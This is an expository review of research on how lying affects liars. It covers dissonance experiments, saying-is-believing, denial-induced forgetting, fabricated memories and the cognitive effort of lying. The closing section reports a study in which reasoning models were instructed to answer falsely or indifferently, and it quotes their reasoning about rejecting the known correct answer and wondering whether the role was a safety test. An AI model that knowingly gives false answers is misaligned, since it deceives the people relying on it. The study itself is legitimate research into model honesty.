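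The experimenter then explained, falsely, that the study compared people who came to the tasks knowing nothing about them with people who had first heard from a hired student how enjoyable they were. Students in the control group heard nothing more. With the others, the experimenter became hesitant and embarrassed, said that the hired student had cancelled and the next participant was already waiting, and asked whether they would take over and be on call in future. Some were offered $1 for this and some $20, worth more than $200 today. Those who agreed sat down with a young woman, who was secretly working for the experimenters, and told her that the tasks had been fun. She answered that a friend had found them boring and had advised her to get out of the experiment. Most of the men assured her that the tasks were very interesting.

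Finally, an interviewer who did not know which group the student was in asked him to rate the tasks. To encourage frank answers, the experimenters made the interview look like part of a separate review of experiments, which the course instructor had announced in class.

| Group | How enjoyable the tasks were (−5 to +5) | Wish to join a similar experiment (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
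| Lied for $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The students who lied for $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than either of the other groups did, and both differences were statistically significant. The answers about joining a similar experiment followed the same pattern, but varied so much that chance could explain the differences between groups. The three groups gave almost the same answers about how much they had learned from the experiment, so lying for $1 had not made students more positive about everything.

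The figures in the table cover only 60 of the 71 students. Of the 11 whom Festinger and Carlsmith left out, five suspected the real purpose, three refused the job, two told the woman that they had been hired to call a boring experiment fun, and one demanded her phone number so that he could explain later. Seven of the 11 had been offered $1. Students who refuse to lie, or confess at once, are probably among the least likely to convince themselves. If those seven had rated the tasks as the control group did, the average for everyone offered $1 would have been about 0.9 instead of 1.35. That would have narrowed the gap between the groups, which had only about 20 people each.

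The control group's average was also close to neutral, so for some students, calling the tasks interesting may have been more of an exaggeration than a lie.

### Why a small payment might change more

It would be natural to expect the larger payment to change opinions more. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicts the opposite. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict, such as "those tasks were dull" and "I told her they were fun". A good reason for having said it makes the conflict easier to bear. Festinger and Carlsmith express the total dissonance as a fraction:

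dissonance = D / (D + C)

D stands for everything that conflicts with the statement, and C for everything that justifies having made it. If the student's low opinion of the tasks counts for 4, a dollar for 1 and $20 for 12, the dissonance is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, after the small payment and 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25, after the large one. These numbers are invented, and the experimenters measured neither D nor C, so the theory predicted only which group would change more. The student can't take back what he said, but he can decide that the tasks were not so bad. He should feel the most pressure to do this when the payment was barely enough to make him lie.

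In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem offered a rival explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. He argued that people often infer their own attitudes from what they have done, much as an onlooker would. An onlooker who hears a man praise the tasks for $1 will suppose that he meant it. If the man was paid $20, the onlooker will attribute the praise to the money and learn little about his opinion. A student who reasons about himself in this way will also rate the tasks higher after the smaller payment. McKay and colleagues' idea of self-signalling is similar.

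If Festinger is right, the student starts with a low opinion of the tasks and gives it up because holding it is unpleasant after saying the opposite. He has changed his belief because of a motive, despite the evidence of a very dull hour, and this comes close to self-deception as Mele describes it. If Bem is right, the student is only mistaken about himself, and no motive is needed to explain the mistake.

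People may also be persuaded by the arguments they come up with. In earlier experiments by Irving Janis and Bert King, people who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved towards it more than people who read out a prepared one. Perhaps the men paid $1 tried harder to sound convincing. Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations and had two people rate them without knowing what each man had been paid. The men paid $20 scored slightly higher on every measure, including persuasiveness, so the smaller payment had not produced better arguments.

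### The test in 39 laboratories

Later experimenters mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. They had students write an essay supporting a policy the students opposed, and either reminded them that they could refuse or just told them to write it. According to dissonance theory, an order justifies writing the essay as $20 justified telling the lie, so students who write by choice should change their minds more.

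Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in 39 laboratories across 19 countries in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. They based the study on a 1983 experiment with ten students in each group, which had found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, compared with around 0.4 for a typical effect in social psychology.

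In nearly all the laboratories, the essay had to support an increase in the students' own tuition fees. Students had up to five minutes to write and believed their arguments would go to a university committee. One group first agreed to write the essay and signed a form saying they knew this was voluntary. A second group was told to write the essay. A third also agreed freely, but wrote about other policies the committee might consider. All three groups then rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favour).

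The students who chose to argue for higher fees rated the increase 2.60 on average, and those who were told to do so rated it 2.66. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and the confidence interval ruled out all but a very small effect of choice. Students noticed the reminder, since those who received it rated their freedom to decline at 6.5 out of 9, against 4.4 for those who did not.

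Arguing for the increase raised students' support for it by roughly half a point on a nine-point scale, though they were still firmly against paying more. Students who wrote about other policies gave the increase only 2.14, which is 0.26 standard deviations below the group that chose to argue for it. Most students had also given their opinion at least a week earlier. Since then, those who argued for higher fees had moved about one point towards them, compared with about half a point for those who wrote about something else.

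Critics pointed out that students given no choice had still felt moderately free, and so might have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that nine earlier studies had recorded even more freedom in their no-choice groups and had still counted as support for the theory. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data and found that students who argued for the fee increase moved towards supporting it only if they said they had felt free to choose. That fits the theory, but those feelings were not randomly assigned. Students strongly opposed to higher fees might have resented the task, and so felt less free, and also have been less willing to change their minds.

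The older experiments are weak evidence against this result. Sleegers and colleagues collected about a hundred studies that used the essay method and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. None of the earlier studies had registered its plans in advance. With 20 people per group, as in 1959, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only about one time in eight. The differences Festinger and Carlsmith reported come to 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations. Either telling a lie for a small payment changes people much more than writing an essay does, or the 1959 figures are too high.

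The replication can't show which, because it did not vary payment and nobody in it had to lie. The instructions were to give arguments for one side "whatever one's personal opinion", and a student can list reasons for higher fees without claiming to want them. The result does weaken the theory that made the $1 finding seem plausible. If a good excuse keeps people from changing their minds, students who were told to write the essay should not have changed theirs.

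It is also unclear why the essays had any effect. Students who argued for higher fees reported feeling more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, which Vaidis and colleagues treat as evidence against Bem's account. But among the students who had chosen to argue for the increase, those who felt worse were less favourable to it afterwards. Dissonance theory could allow for this if changing one's mind relieves the discomfort. A simpler explanation is that students who hated the idea of higher fees also hated arguing for them. The essays may have shifted opinion only because spending five minutes looking for a policy's good points makes it seem slightly better, as preparation may have done for the debaters described earlier.

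### Remembering the version one told

Researchers have also studied what people remember after adapting a description to please a listener. In the original experiment, published by Higgins and Rholes in 1978, participants read a short essay about a person's behavior, learned whether their listener liked or disliked the person, and then described the person for that listener. If the essay described a man who rarely changed his mind, for example, a speaker might call him determined to a listener who liked him and stubborn to one who didn't. When speakers later tried to recall the original essay, they tended to remember it as more or less flattering, in line with what they had told the listener. Higgins and Rholes called this the "saying-is-believing" effect.

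Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) note that the effect disappeared in the 1978 experiment when participants expected to send a message but never produced one, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to cause it. The participants who sent no message had read the same material and expected the same listener as those who sent one, which makes this better evidence that saying something matters than the essay experiments provide.

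But the effect seems to depend on the listener. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) explain it by "shared reality", the experience of seeing something as another person does. On this account, speakers come to believe the version they adapted to a listener because that listener, whom they trust, appears to confirm it. When German participants described someone to a Turkish listener, the bias in memory was weaker unless they had reason to treat the listener as an authority. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, in *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, found that the bias appeared when the audience was three Turks who all agreed about the person.

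This makes the effect a poor model of most lying. A seller might well remember the test drive more fondly if the buyer knows a lot about cars and likes this one, but a seller who thinks the buyer is a fool has no reason to treat the buyer's enthusiasm as evidence about the gearbox. Speakers in these experiments also had ambiguous material to describe, so they could please the listener through their choice of words without saying anything they believed false.

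Other researchers have replicated the effect, but not every time. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) found that the audience's attitude changed both descriptions and memories, whether people communicated online or in person. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (2021) found no overall effect of the audience's attitude. Impressions shifted only when the audience seemed both united and trustworthy. This fits the shared-reality account, but it is also the kind of exception researchers can find after a main result fails. *The Audience-Tuning Effect of Negative Stereotypes in Communication* (2021), with about 40 participants, reported a shift in memory for information related to a stereotype and none for neutral information. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so neutral information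 may not be an exception. The effect's usual size is hard to judge because it does not seem to have had a large registered test like the one Vaidis and colleagues gave the essay method.

### Opinions and plain facts

There is good evidence that arguing for a position moves people's opinions slightly towards it. There is much less evidence that telling a lie does so, and it comes largely from Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment with 60 students. Neither experiment shows anyone coming to believe a plain falsehood. Festinger and Carlsmith asked how enjoyable the tasks were, and a student who wanted to think better of an hour of turning pegs could decide that it had been restful or had contributed to science. He would have had far less room for reinterpretation if they had paid him to say, falsely, that the tray held 50 spools.

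The debaters changed their factual beliefs as well as their attitudes, but debaters are often unsure of the facts behind a motion and have no personal experience to check them against, whereas liars usually do have such experience. A seller who tells twenty buyers that a car is a pleasure to drive may come to enjoy driving it a little more. But if the seller also lies that the gearbox was replaced in March, believing the lie would require forgetting that it was never replaced or remembering a replacement that didn't happen.

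## What lying does to the liar's memory

Psychologists usually study fabrication, false denial and feigned amnesia separately because these lies affect memory differently. Someone selling a car fabricates by claiming to have replaced the gearbox when they didn't. The seller makes a false denial by saying that no mechanic inspected the car when one did, and feigns amnesia by admitting the inspection but pretending not to remember what the mechanic found.

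### Denying what happened

Otgaar, Romeo and colleagues (2017), in *Forgetting having denied*, used what has become the standard procedure for false denials. Volunteers at Maastricht University watched a six-and-a-half-minute video of an electrician called Eric stealing things from a house. They answered questions about it honestly, played a computer game, and were then interviewed again. In the second interview, half of them answered honestly again, and the other half had to deny every detail. When asked what vehicle Eric had arrived in, for example, they replied that he had not arrived in one. A day later, many of the volunteers took a recognition test in which they said, for each detail, whether they had talked about it the day before and whether they had seen it in the video.

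The deniers remembered the video as well as everyone else, but they forgot more of what they had talked about, an effect called denial-induced forgetting. They recognised 78% of the details they had discussed, while the honest group recognised 91%. In a second experiment, the figures were 77% and 94%.

The question about talking is slightly ambiguous, since someone who said Eric had no vehicle may not think of this as talking about his van. At the end of the second experiment, the researchers told participants which discussed details they had left out. Deniers were more likely than the others to say they still couldn't remember discussing them.

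A less ambiguous test is to ask people whether the interviewer mentioned something. Li and Liu (2021), in *Involvement Modulates the Effects of Deception on Memory in Daily Life*, set up a small shop in their institute and had people pick ten of its 20 products. One interviewer then asked about five of the products each person had picked, and another asked about five that the shop didn't sell. Liars had to deny buying the products they had picked and claim to have bought the ones the shop didn't sell. Two days later, liars didn't remember being asked about 31% of the purchases the interviewer had mentioned, compared with 15% for honest shoppers. Both groups forgot only about 11% of what they had bought.

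Other participants only imagined shopping and ticked products on a list. In this group, liars and truth-tellers both failed to recognise about 30% of the items. Li and Liu conclude that denial-induced forgetting requires involvement in the event. But the liars did equally badly whether or not they had visited the shop, and only the honest visitors did better. This may be because telling the truth about something one has done makes the conversation easier to remember, not because lying makes it harder.

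The liars also lost track of whom they had lied to. When shown photographs of the two interviewers, liars who had visited the shop picked the wrong one 45% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Honest visitors were wrong 23% of the time. Forgetting who heard the lie may matter more to a liar than forgetting the facts. For example, a seller might tell a buyer that no mechanic ever saw the car, forget having told that buyer, and later show them the mechanic's bill.

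Li, Liu and Liu (2022), in *More Lies Lead to More Memory Impairments in Daily Life*, repeated the shop experiment with a group who only made denials. This group failed to recognise 34% of the purchases they had denied, compared with 16% for truth-tellers, but they recalled their shopping slightly better than the truth-tellers.

In a few experiments, denying an event did weaken memory of it. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) reviews several of them. In one, people recalled fewer details correctly if they had denied them four times rather than once. In another, people who falsely denied details of an emotional event later remembered less of it. The most recent review, Nair and Reddy's *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* (2026), reports that the event was a plane crash in virtual reality and that an honest memory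 test before the denial seemed to protect memory of the details it covered. The volunteers who watched Eric all took such a test, so that procedure may underestimate the effect of denial on someone who never tells the truth first.

Most of these participants denied things they had only seen. Nair and Reddy also describe an experiment in which people denied things they had done themselves. Repeated denial did not simply erase the memory, so Nair and Reddy warn against assuming that guilty suspects who keep denying a crime will forget committing it.

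### Pretending to have forgotten

About 30% of violent offenders claim not to remember their crime, according to the review by Otgaar and colleagues. In the first experiment on how this pretence affects memory, participants read about a crime and imagined committing it. One group then pretended to have forgotten it, while another described it truthfully. A week later, both groups tried to recall the crime honestly, and those who had pretended remembered fewer details.

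The honest group probably remembered more than the people who had pretended to forget because recalling something makes it easier to recall again. Later experiments added a third group, who answered no questions until the final test, and this group did about as well as the pretenders. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, but the result suggests that pretending to forget weakens memory no more than keeping quiet does.

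The same may be true of false denials. In an experiment by Vieira and Lane, which Otgaar and colleagues describe, people saw pictures, then truthfully described some of them and denied having seen others. Two days later, they had more trouble remembering the pictures they had denied seeing than those they had described. But they remembered the denied pictures no worse than pictures they hadn't talked about.

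People who pretend to have forgotten a crime sometimes also make up a story, such as having been somewhere else at the time. In the experiments that Otgaar and colleagues review, those who added false details later reported the most things that never happened, while those who only left things out remembered the least.

### Inventing what never happened

The psychologist Danielle Polage has done much of the research on whether people come to believe events they have invented. In *Fabrication deflation?* (Polage, 2004), participants rated how likely it was that various events had happened to them, tried to convince other people that false stories were true, and then rated the events again. Most considered the events less likely after lying about them, an effect Polage calls "fabrication deflation". But in each of two studies, between 10 and 16% of participants expressed maximum belief after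 lying that the event had happened.

Polage left open whether these people had formed a false memory or the lie had reminded them of something real. A woman who invents a story about getting lost in a shop at age five may then remember that she did once get lost in one. Experimenters can check someone's memory of a video against the video itself, but they rarely have a record of someone's childhood.

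Polage (2017), in *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, measured how much lying about an event changes the liar's belief that it happened. The 45 students in the analysis had rated events from before they were ten on a scale from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did happen). For each student, Polage chose four events with low ratings, ideally 2, and randomly assigned them to four treatments. The student prepared lies about two of the events by answering written questions, such as where they had been and who was with them. The student then tried to convince an interviewer that one of these events, and one they had not prepared, had happened. Two weeks later, the students rated the events again.

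| What the student did with the event | Average rise in belief (8-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Prepared a lie and told it | 1.51 |
| Told a lie without preparing it | 1.02 |
| Prepared a lie but never told it | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.44 |

Ratings rose even for the event the student had not lied about. This was to be expected, because Polage had picked events with low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer a second time. Telling a lie added about 0.65 points to this rise, a statistically significant effect. Preparing the lie had no statistically significant effect. On average, a student who started at 2 and told a prepared lie would have ended at about 3.5, which is still on the "did not happen" side of the scale.

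The averages don't show whether many students became slightly less certain or a few became convinced. A student who starts at 2 can fall by only one point but can rise by six. If one student in six went from 2 to 8 and the others didn't move, the average would rise by a full point. A higher average is therefore compatible with Polage's earlier finding that most people became surer of the truth.

Polage also looked for traits of people who come to believe their own lies. In two experiments in *Fabrication inflation increases as source monitoring ability decreases* (Polage, 2012), belief rose more for invented events than for comparison events. In one experiment, the size of the rise was related to how often people said they lied, how uncomfortable lying made them, and how prone they were to dissociation, such as realising that they can't remember part of a car journey. The 2017 experiment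 found no significant link with dissociation, so that link is doubtful.

False denials can also change beliefs about childhood. In *Liar, liar* (Polage, 2018), people who consistently denied likely events became less sure that they had happened. This drop was larger than the rise in belief when people consistently claimed that unlikely events had happened. In *Denial-induced forgetting* (2016), which used pictures and a video, participants' own denials instead undermined their memory, while an experimenter's false denials appeared to reduce their belief. The age of the memory may explain the difference, since most people are less sure what happened when they were seven than what they saw in a video that day.

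The strongest evidence that people don't come to believe their inventions is in *Adopting a fictitious autobiography* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020). It opens with Joseph Hirt, who said for many years that he had escaped from Auschwitz. He admitted in 2016 that he had made it up, after a history teacher produced evidence against the story. To test how living with such a story affects belief, the researchers had 40 people take on the identity of "Robin Miller", a business student who loves baking. The participants practised acting techniques and kept a journal every day for a week. A week after that, they tried to convince an interviewer that they were Robin. A control group of 39 wrote and talked about their real childhoods.

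Riesthuis and colleagues tracked belief in three childhood events that fitted Robin's life: getting stuck in a tree, baking one's own birthday cake, and helping to make cupcakes for a school sale. On a scale running in the same direction as Polage's, the liars' average rating was 3.3 at the start. After the interview, it was 5.4 when they answered as Robin and 3.2 when they answered as themselves, slightly below the control group's 3.4. One liar and two members of the control group had moved from thinking the events had not happened to thinking they had. About half the participants answered again a year later, and the two groups' averages were then almost identical.

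This deception was longer and more elaborate than any of Polage's, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. But the experiment can't rule out a small effect. Given the size of the groups and the spread of their ratings, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of nearly 0.9 points, so the experiment could just about have missed an increase as large as the 0.65 points that Polage found. Also, the tree was the only thing the researchers explicitly told participants to lie about. They merely implied the baking.

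Some other experiments provide better evidence of false memories. *Lying Creates Persistent False Memories* (Frenda, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,003 people wrote false stories about childhood events, with plausible sensory details. They were later more likely to report sincere memories of those events than of events they had not written about, and the memories were still there a month later. The study was a conference poster, and its summary doesn't give the size of the effect. In the experiment on performed actions that Nair and Reddy describe, 30 people repeatedly claimed to have done something they had only imagined, and 16 of them later reported having done it.

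### How a lie could change a memory

Psychologists explain many false memories as confusion about where the memory came from. People judge whether a memory is real or invented by its content. Sights, sounds and feelings suggest that something happened, while traces of mental effort suggest that it was imagined. A seller who falsely says a car has a new gearbox may have pictured the garage that fitted it and made up a price. If he later recalls the garage but not the effort of inventing it, he may mistake what he imagined for a real memory.

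The time since the lie could explain why belief rises in some cases and falls in others. Soon after lying, a person remembers making the story up, which may make the truth clearer. Later, the person may forget the effort of inventing the story but still remember the story itself. In one of Polage's 2012 experiments, belief rose more when participants invented the lie and gave their final rating in separate sessions. In an experiment that Otgaar and colleagues review, participants had to answer questions about events that never occurred in a film they had watched. A week later, they rarely claimed to have seen what they had made up, but after eight weeks they did so nearly half the time. These participants were guessing on instruction and not trying to deceive anyone, so their guesses may have been easier to mistake for memories than lies would be.

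Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that two weeks of lying left their participants with an unusually clear memory of having lied, which would explain why they did not come to believe the story. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain both a rise and a fall in belief needs to predict which will occur. For the 2017 experiment, Polage predicted that people would more easily recognise an improvised lie as their own invention, because improvising a lie takes more effort than repeating a prepared one. Belief did rise less for improvised lies, by 1.02 points compared with 1.51 for prepared ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

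Polage also considers motivated forgetting. A liar who feels bad about lying may want the story to be true and so accept it on weaker evidence, as in Mele's account of self-deception. That would explain why people in the 2012 study who felt uncomfortable about lying were more likely to believe their inventions. But the discomfort was not randomly assigned, and among the students who chose to argue for higher tuition fees, greater discomfort was associated with less support for higher fees.

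Neither explanation fits denial-induced forgetting well, because a person who just says "no" has invented almost nothing. Some researchers think holding back the true answer makes the conversation harder to recall later. Others think the effort of lying leaves less attention for remembering the interview. Nair and Reddy conclude that memory tests alone can't distinguish these accounts, and they found no published study that recorded brain activity to test them.

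### Lies that people choose to tell

In most of these experiments, people lied because a researcher told them to. They had no reason to feel guilty and little reason to want the lie to be true, so the experiments are a poor test of motivated forgetting. *Who did I lie to that day?* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2022) makes a similar criticism of earlier work, and people in its mock shop chose whether to lie.

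Li and Liu (2023), in *The effect of lying on memory in daily life*, compared chosen lies with instructed ones. They offered 80 shoppers a small extra payment if they chose to lie, and 42 did. They told another 40 to lie. Chosen lies harmed memory of the interview more than instructed lies did when each group was compared with the honest group, but the difference between the two groups of liars was not significant. People who choose to lie for money may also differ from those who refuse. An earlier shop experiment that offered a choice found no denial-induced forgetting of the purchases that liars denied, so it is unclear whether choosing to lie harms memory more than being told to lie.

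The shop experiments did not study the lies people tell at home or at work, although several have "daily life" in their titles. Diaries can record such lies. *A Qualitative Study of Truthful, Deceptive, and Mixed Interactions* (Cacuci, Masip and Visu-Petra, 2026) used a daily diary to examine what people say when they are honest, deceptive or something in between, but not what they remember later. No diary study seems to have recorded people's real lies alongside the truth and then tested their memory months afterwards. *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory* (Battista and Otgaar, 2022) surveyed 70 papers and found that it was hard to generalise from them to real situations, and that researchers often had no direct check on whether their instructions had worked.

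The short delay between lying and testing is another problem. Most of the denial experiments tested people after a day or two, and the students in Polage's 2017 study gave their final ratings after two weeks, whereas people can keep up a lie for years. The year-long follow-up of the Robin Miller experiment is reassuring, but only 21 of the liars took part.

The best-supported effect so far is on memory of the conversation. Liars often forget what was discussed and whom they lied to, but they usually remember what happened about as well as if they had kept quiet. Their belief in invented events sometimes rises, typically for uncertain childhood events and by about a point on Polage's scale, though a minority may become fully convinced. A seller who has falsely told twenty buyers about a new gearbox will probably still know that there isn't one, but may forget which buyers heard the story.

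## The mental effort of lying, and its counterpart in reasoning models

A seller who lies when a buyer asks about a worn-out gearbox has to work harder than one who tells the truth. The liar has to recall the truth, avoid saying it, make up an answer that fits everything the buyer has already heard, and watch whether the buyer believes it. Psychologists call a task's demand on attention and short-term memory its cognitive load. According to the cognitive-load theory of lying, lies usually demand more than truths do. Von Hippel and Trivers count relief from this effort among the benefits of believing one's own falsehood.

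Why lying takes effort matters to whether a deceiver has to believe the falsehood. If lying is hard because liars have to hold back the truth, they must still know it. But inventing a story and watching a listener could be hard work even for someone who no longer knew what had happened.

### How much longer a lie takes

Experimenters usually measure the effort of lying by timing people's answers. In the Sheffield lie test, a computer shows simple questions, such as "Are you a student?", and participants press the key for the true answer or the false one, depending on the colour shown. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) pooled 114 experiments using this test or similar ones, with 3,307 participants. In the experiments that reported average times, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths.

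The overall effect was 1.26 standard deviations, or 1.05 after a correction for experiments that probably went unpublished because they found little. The standard deviation measures how much the gap in response time between lies and truths varies from person to person. If those gaps follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.05 means that about 85% of people are slower when they lie. None of the 114 experiments found that lies were reliably faster. Suchotzki and colleagues had excluded another experiment that did, because its design mixed up lying with giving a common answer.

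A buyer would not notice a delay of 115 milliseconds. Two earlier reviews of interview experiments found almost no difference in response time between liars and truth-tellers (0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations). Suchotzki and colleagues point out that those experimenters often used stopwatches and took few measurements, which is a good reason to trust the computer tests more. But a buyer cannot time answers any more precisely than those experimenters did, so a seller who believed the falsehood would gain little from answering faster. The benefit might be greater over a long conversation, in which a liar has to keep a whole story consistent.

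The gap was smaller, though still large, when experimenters urged participants to lie convincingly. In 17 further experiments, participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, for example by slowing down their true answers. The gap in those experiments was 0.13 standard deviations, which is not clearly different from zero. People can therefore hide the extra effort while knowing that they are lying.

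### What takes the extra time

In *Lying relies on the truth*, Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere (2014) tested whether liars bring the truth to mind before they lie. They gave 26 students the Sheffield test, but printed an irrelevant "yes" or "no" above and below the key word of each question. The students lied faster and made fewer mistakes when the screen showed the true answer than when it showed the false one. The false answer should have helped more if lying only required people to produce it. Debey and colleagues conclude that people can construct a lie in two steps, first working out the true answer and then changing it.

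That is good evidence that these liars still knew the truth, but the test almost forces them to use it. They find out whether to lie only when the question appears, and the easiest way to produce a false "yes" or "no" is to reverse the true answer. A seller who has already prepared to say "we replaced it in March" may not need to think about the old gearbox.

Holding back the truth explains only part of the extra time that lying takes. In *Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013), people saw a coloured square and named its colour truthfully or falsely. When the square could be one of two colours, there was only one possible lie, and telling it took 53 milliseconds longer than telling the truth. With three colours, people had two lies to choose from, and the difference grew to 129 milliseconds. In another experiment, adding a fourth colour made no clear difference, so people were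 probably not considering each possible lie in turn. If holding back the truth takes 53 milliseconds, then choosing a lie takes the other 76, more than half of the delay with three colours.

Williams and colleagues also compared lies that people chose to tell with lies they told on instruction. The difference in response time between lies and truths was smaller when people chose. It fell from 94 to 62 milliseconds in one experiment and almost disappeared in another, mainly because choosing slowed down the truths. People deciding whether to lie may have both answers in mind and have to set one aside even when they tell the truth.

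These tests have no listener, so they don't measure the effort of watching one. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature* makes the same point about a similar test, in which offenders were slower and made nearly twice as many errors when lying. Because they had no listener to watch and didn't have to decide whether to lie, the extra time and errors had to come from recalling the truth, constructing the lie, or both.

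### Practised lies

Most tests mix lies and truths, so participants practise both. This could explain why Suchotzki and colleagues found no link between the length of a test and the size of the gap, even if practice helps. In *Learning to Lie*, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) varied the mixture. They asked 42 students about things they had or had not done that day, such as drinking water. During training, one group lied in 75% of its answers, another in 50% and a third in 25%. On questions that all three groups answered equally often with lies and truths, the gaps during training were 53, 145 and 239 milliseconds respectively.

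When all three groups went back to lying half the time, these differences remained only on the questions the students had practised. Students who had always lied when practising these questions had a gap of only 24 milliseconds on them, compared with 269 for students who had always answered them truthfully. The exact figures are unreliable because each group had 14 students and the groups differed somewhat before training.

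*When deception becomes easy* suggests that lying may get easier with frequency partly because frequent liars are less likely to lose track of the instruction to lie. On trials where a cue reminded people of the instruction, the gap between lying and telling the truth was about the same however often they had been lying.

The students had told each practised lie about six times during training. This can hardly have convinced any of them that they had not drunk water that day. The false answer had more likely become a habit, so a lie can be quick and easy without the liar believing it.

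In an experiment by Anna Foerster and colleagues, described by Alex Fradera for the British Psychological Society, people with a false alibi took longer to admit what they had done than to deny it. The alibi may have weakened their hold on the truth, or it may simply have come to mind first. Only the first would be a step towards believing the lie. The response times fit both explanations, but the memory experiments favour the second, since liars usually remember what happened about as well as people who kept quiet.

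### Doubts about the load account

If lying uses up most of a person's mental capacity, a second task should slow lies more than truths. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) pooled 21 experiments that tested this on 792 people. Some remembered a string of letters while they answered, and others answered in a foreign language, under time pressure or without enough sleep.

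Without the extra burden, people took an average of 1,019 milliseconds to tell the truth and 1,205 to lie. With it, they took 1,054 and 1,201. The gap shrank because truthful answers slowed while lies hardly changed. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that the burden makes the true answer harder to retrieve. But if people construct a lie by first retrieving the truth, as Debey and colleagues argue, the burden should have slowed lies too. The experiments still show that lies take longer, but give little reason to think that people run short of mental capacity when they lie.

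More recent evidence is similar. In *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, Brennan and Hutchison (2026) found that how well people controlled their attention was related to how quickly they lied, but added mental load was not related to anything they measured.

One problem is that the theory offers several reasons why lying should be hard. In *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2022), Neequaye reviewed 24 publications and found that researchers reused the same reasons unsystematically. This makes it difficult to design a test that the theory could clearly fail. In *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2023), Neequaye examines seven such reasons, including the need to suppress the truth, and concludes that nobody knows how well founded each one is.

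### Counting a model's reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Researchers measure the length of this working in reasoning tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) treat the number of tokens as a counterpart to human response time. They cite earlier research in which models wrote more tokens on problems that people took longer to solve. The comparison is limited because a model that writes more does more computation but is not necessarily running short of attention or memory, as the load theory supposes people are when they lie.

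Morales and colleagues wrote 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some involved applying a rule to a case, while others were about what most people think or what a person ought to do. They tested small versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B. Each model answered every question many times in each of three roles: a truth-teller, a liar "who always says what is actually false", and a "bullshitter" who speaks without regard for whether something is true.

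| Model | Reduction in tokens, truth compared with lies | Reduction in tokens, truth compared with indifference | Correct answers in the indifferent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% | 9.4% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% | 51.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% | 75.3% | 41.2% |

Lies took about twice as many tokens as truths in GPT-OSS and three times as many in Qwen. The figure for Gemma understates the difference because it leaves out answers given without reasoning, which made up 28% of its answers as a truth-teller but 6% as a liar. Gemma's lies took 23% more tokens than truths when it had to apply a rule, but there was no clear difference when it had to say what most people think.

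The liars' answers are also evidence that the models could identify the truth. A model that could not tell which option was correct would choose a wrong one about 75% of the time. When playing liars, the three models chose a wrong one 96 to 98% of the time. In one case, GPT-OSS wrote that the correct answer was D, ruled it out because it was playing a liar, and chose A.

### Why indifference takes so much reasoning

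Morales and colleagues found that the indifferent role took about as many tokens as lying in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29% more than lying in Qwen. They had expected it to take the fewest tokens of the three roles, because indifference should be easy on a simple account of mental load. Someone who doesn't care whether an answer is true has nothing to hold back and need not work out which answer is correct.

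One could object that the models did not behave indifferently. This may hold for Gemma, which chose the correct answer only 12% of the time, when choosing at random would give 25%. It seems to have played the role much as it played the liar, so it may have been avoiding the truth. But the objection fails for GPT-OSS, which chose the correct answer 76% of the time. It cannot have been holding back the truth in most of its answers, yet it used about twice as many tokens as it did when playing the truth-teller.

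The strangeness of the instruction is a better explanation. In its reasoning, Qwen wrote about whether a bullshitter should answer correctly or "just say something", and whether the role was a test of its safety rules. GPT-OSS wrote that its role conflicted with another instruction to think carefully about every question. Developers train these models to be honest, so a model may write more when an instruction goes against that training. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which models tend to give more honest answers the longer they deliberate.

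Lying also involves extra steps. After finding the correct option, a liar has to exclude it and choose among the three others, while a truth-teller can stop there. Williams and colleagues' participants similarly had to choose a false colour. Gemma once wrote that it would pick A arbitrarily and then switched to D, while Qwen sometimes looked for the most plausible wrong answer. Morales and colleagues give these passages as examples but did not count how often each step occurred, so it is unclear how much of the gap these steps explain.

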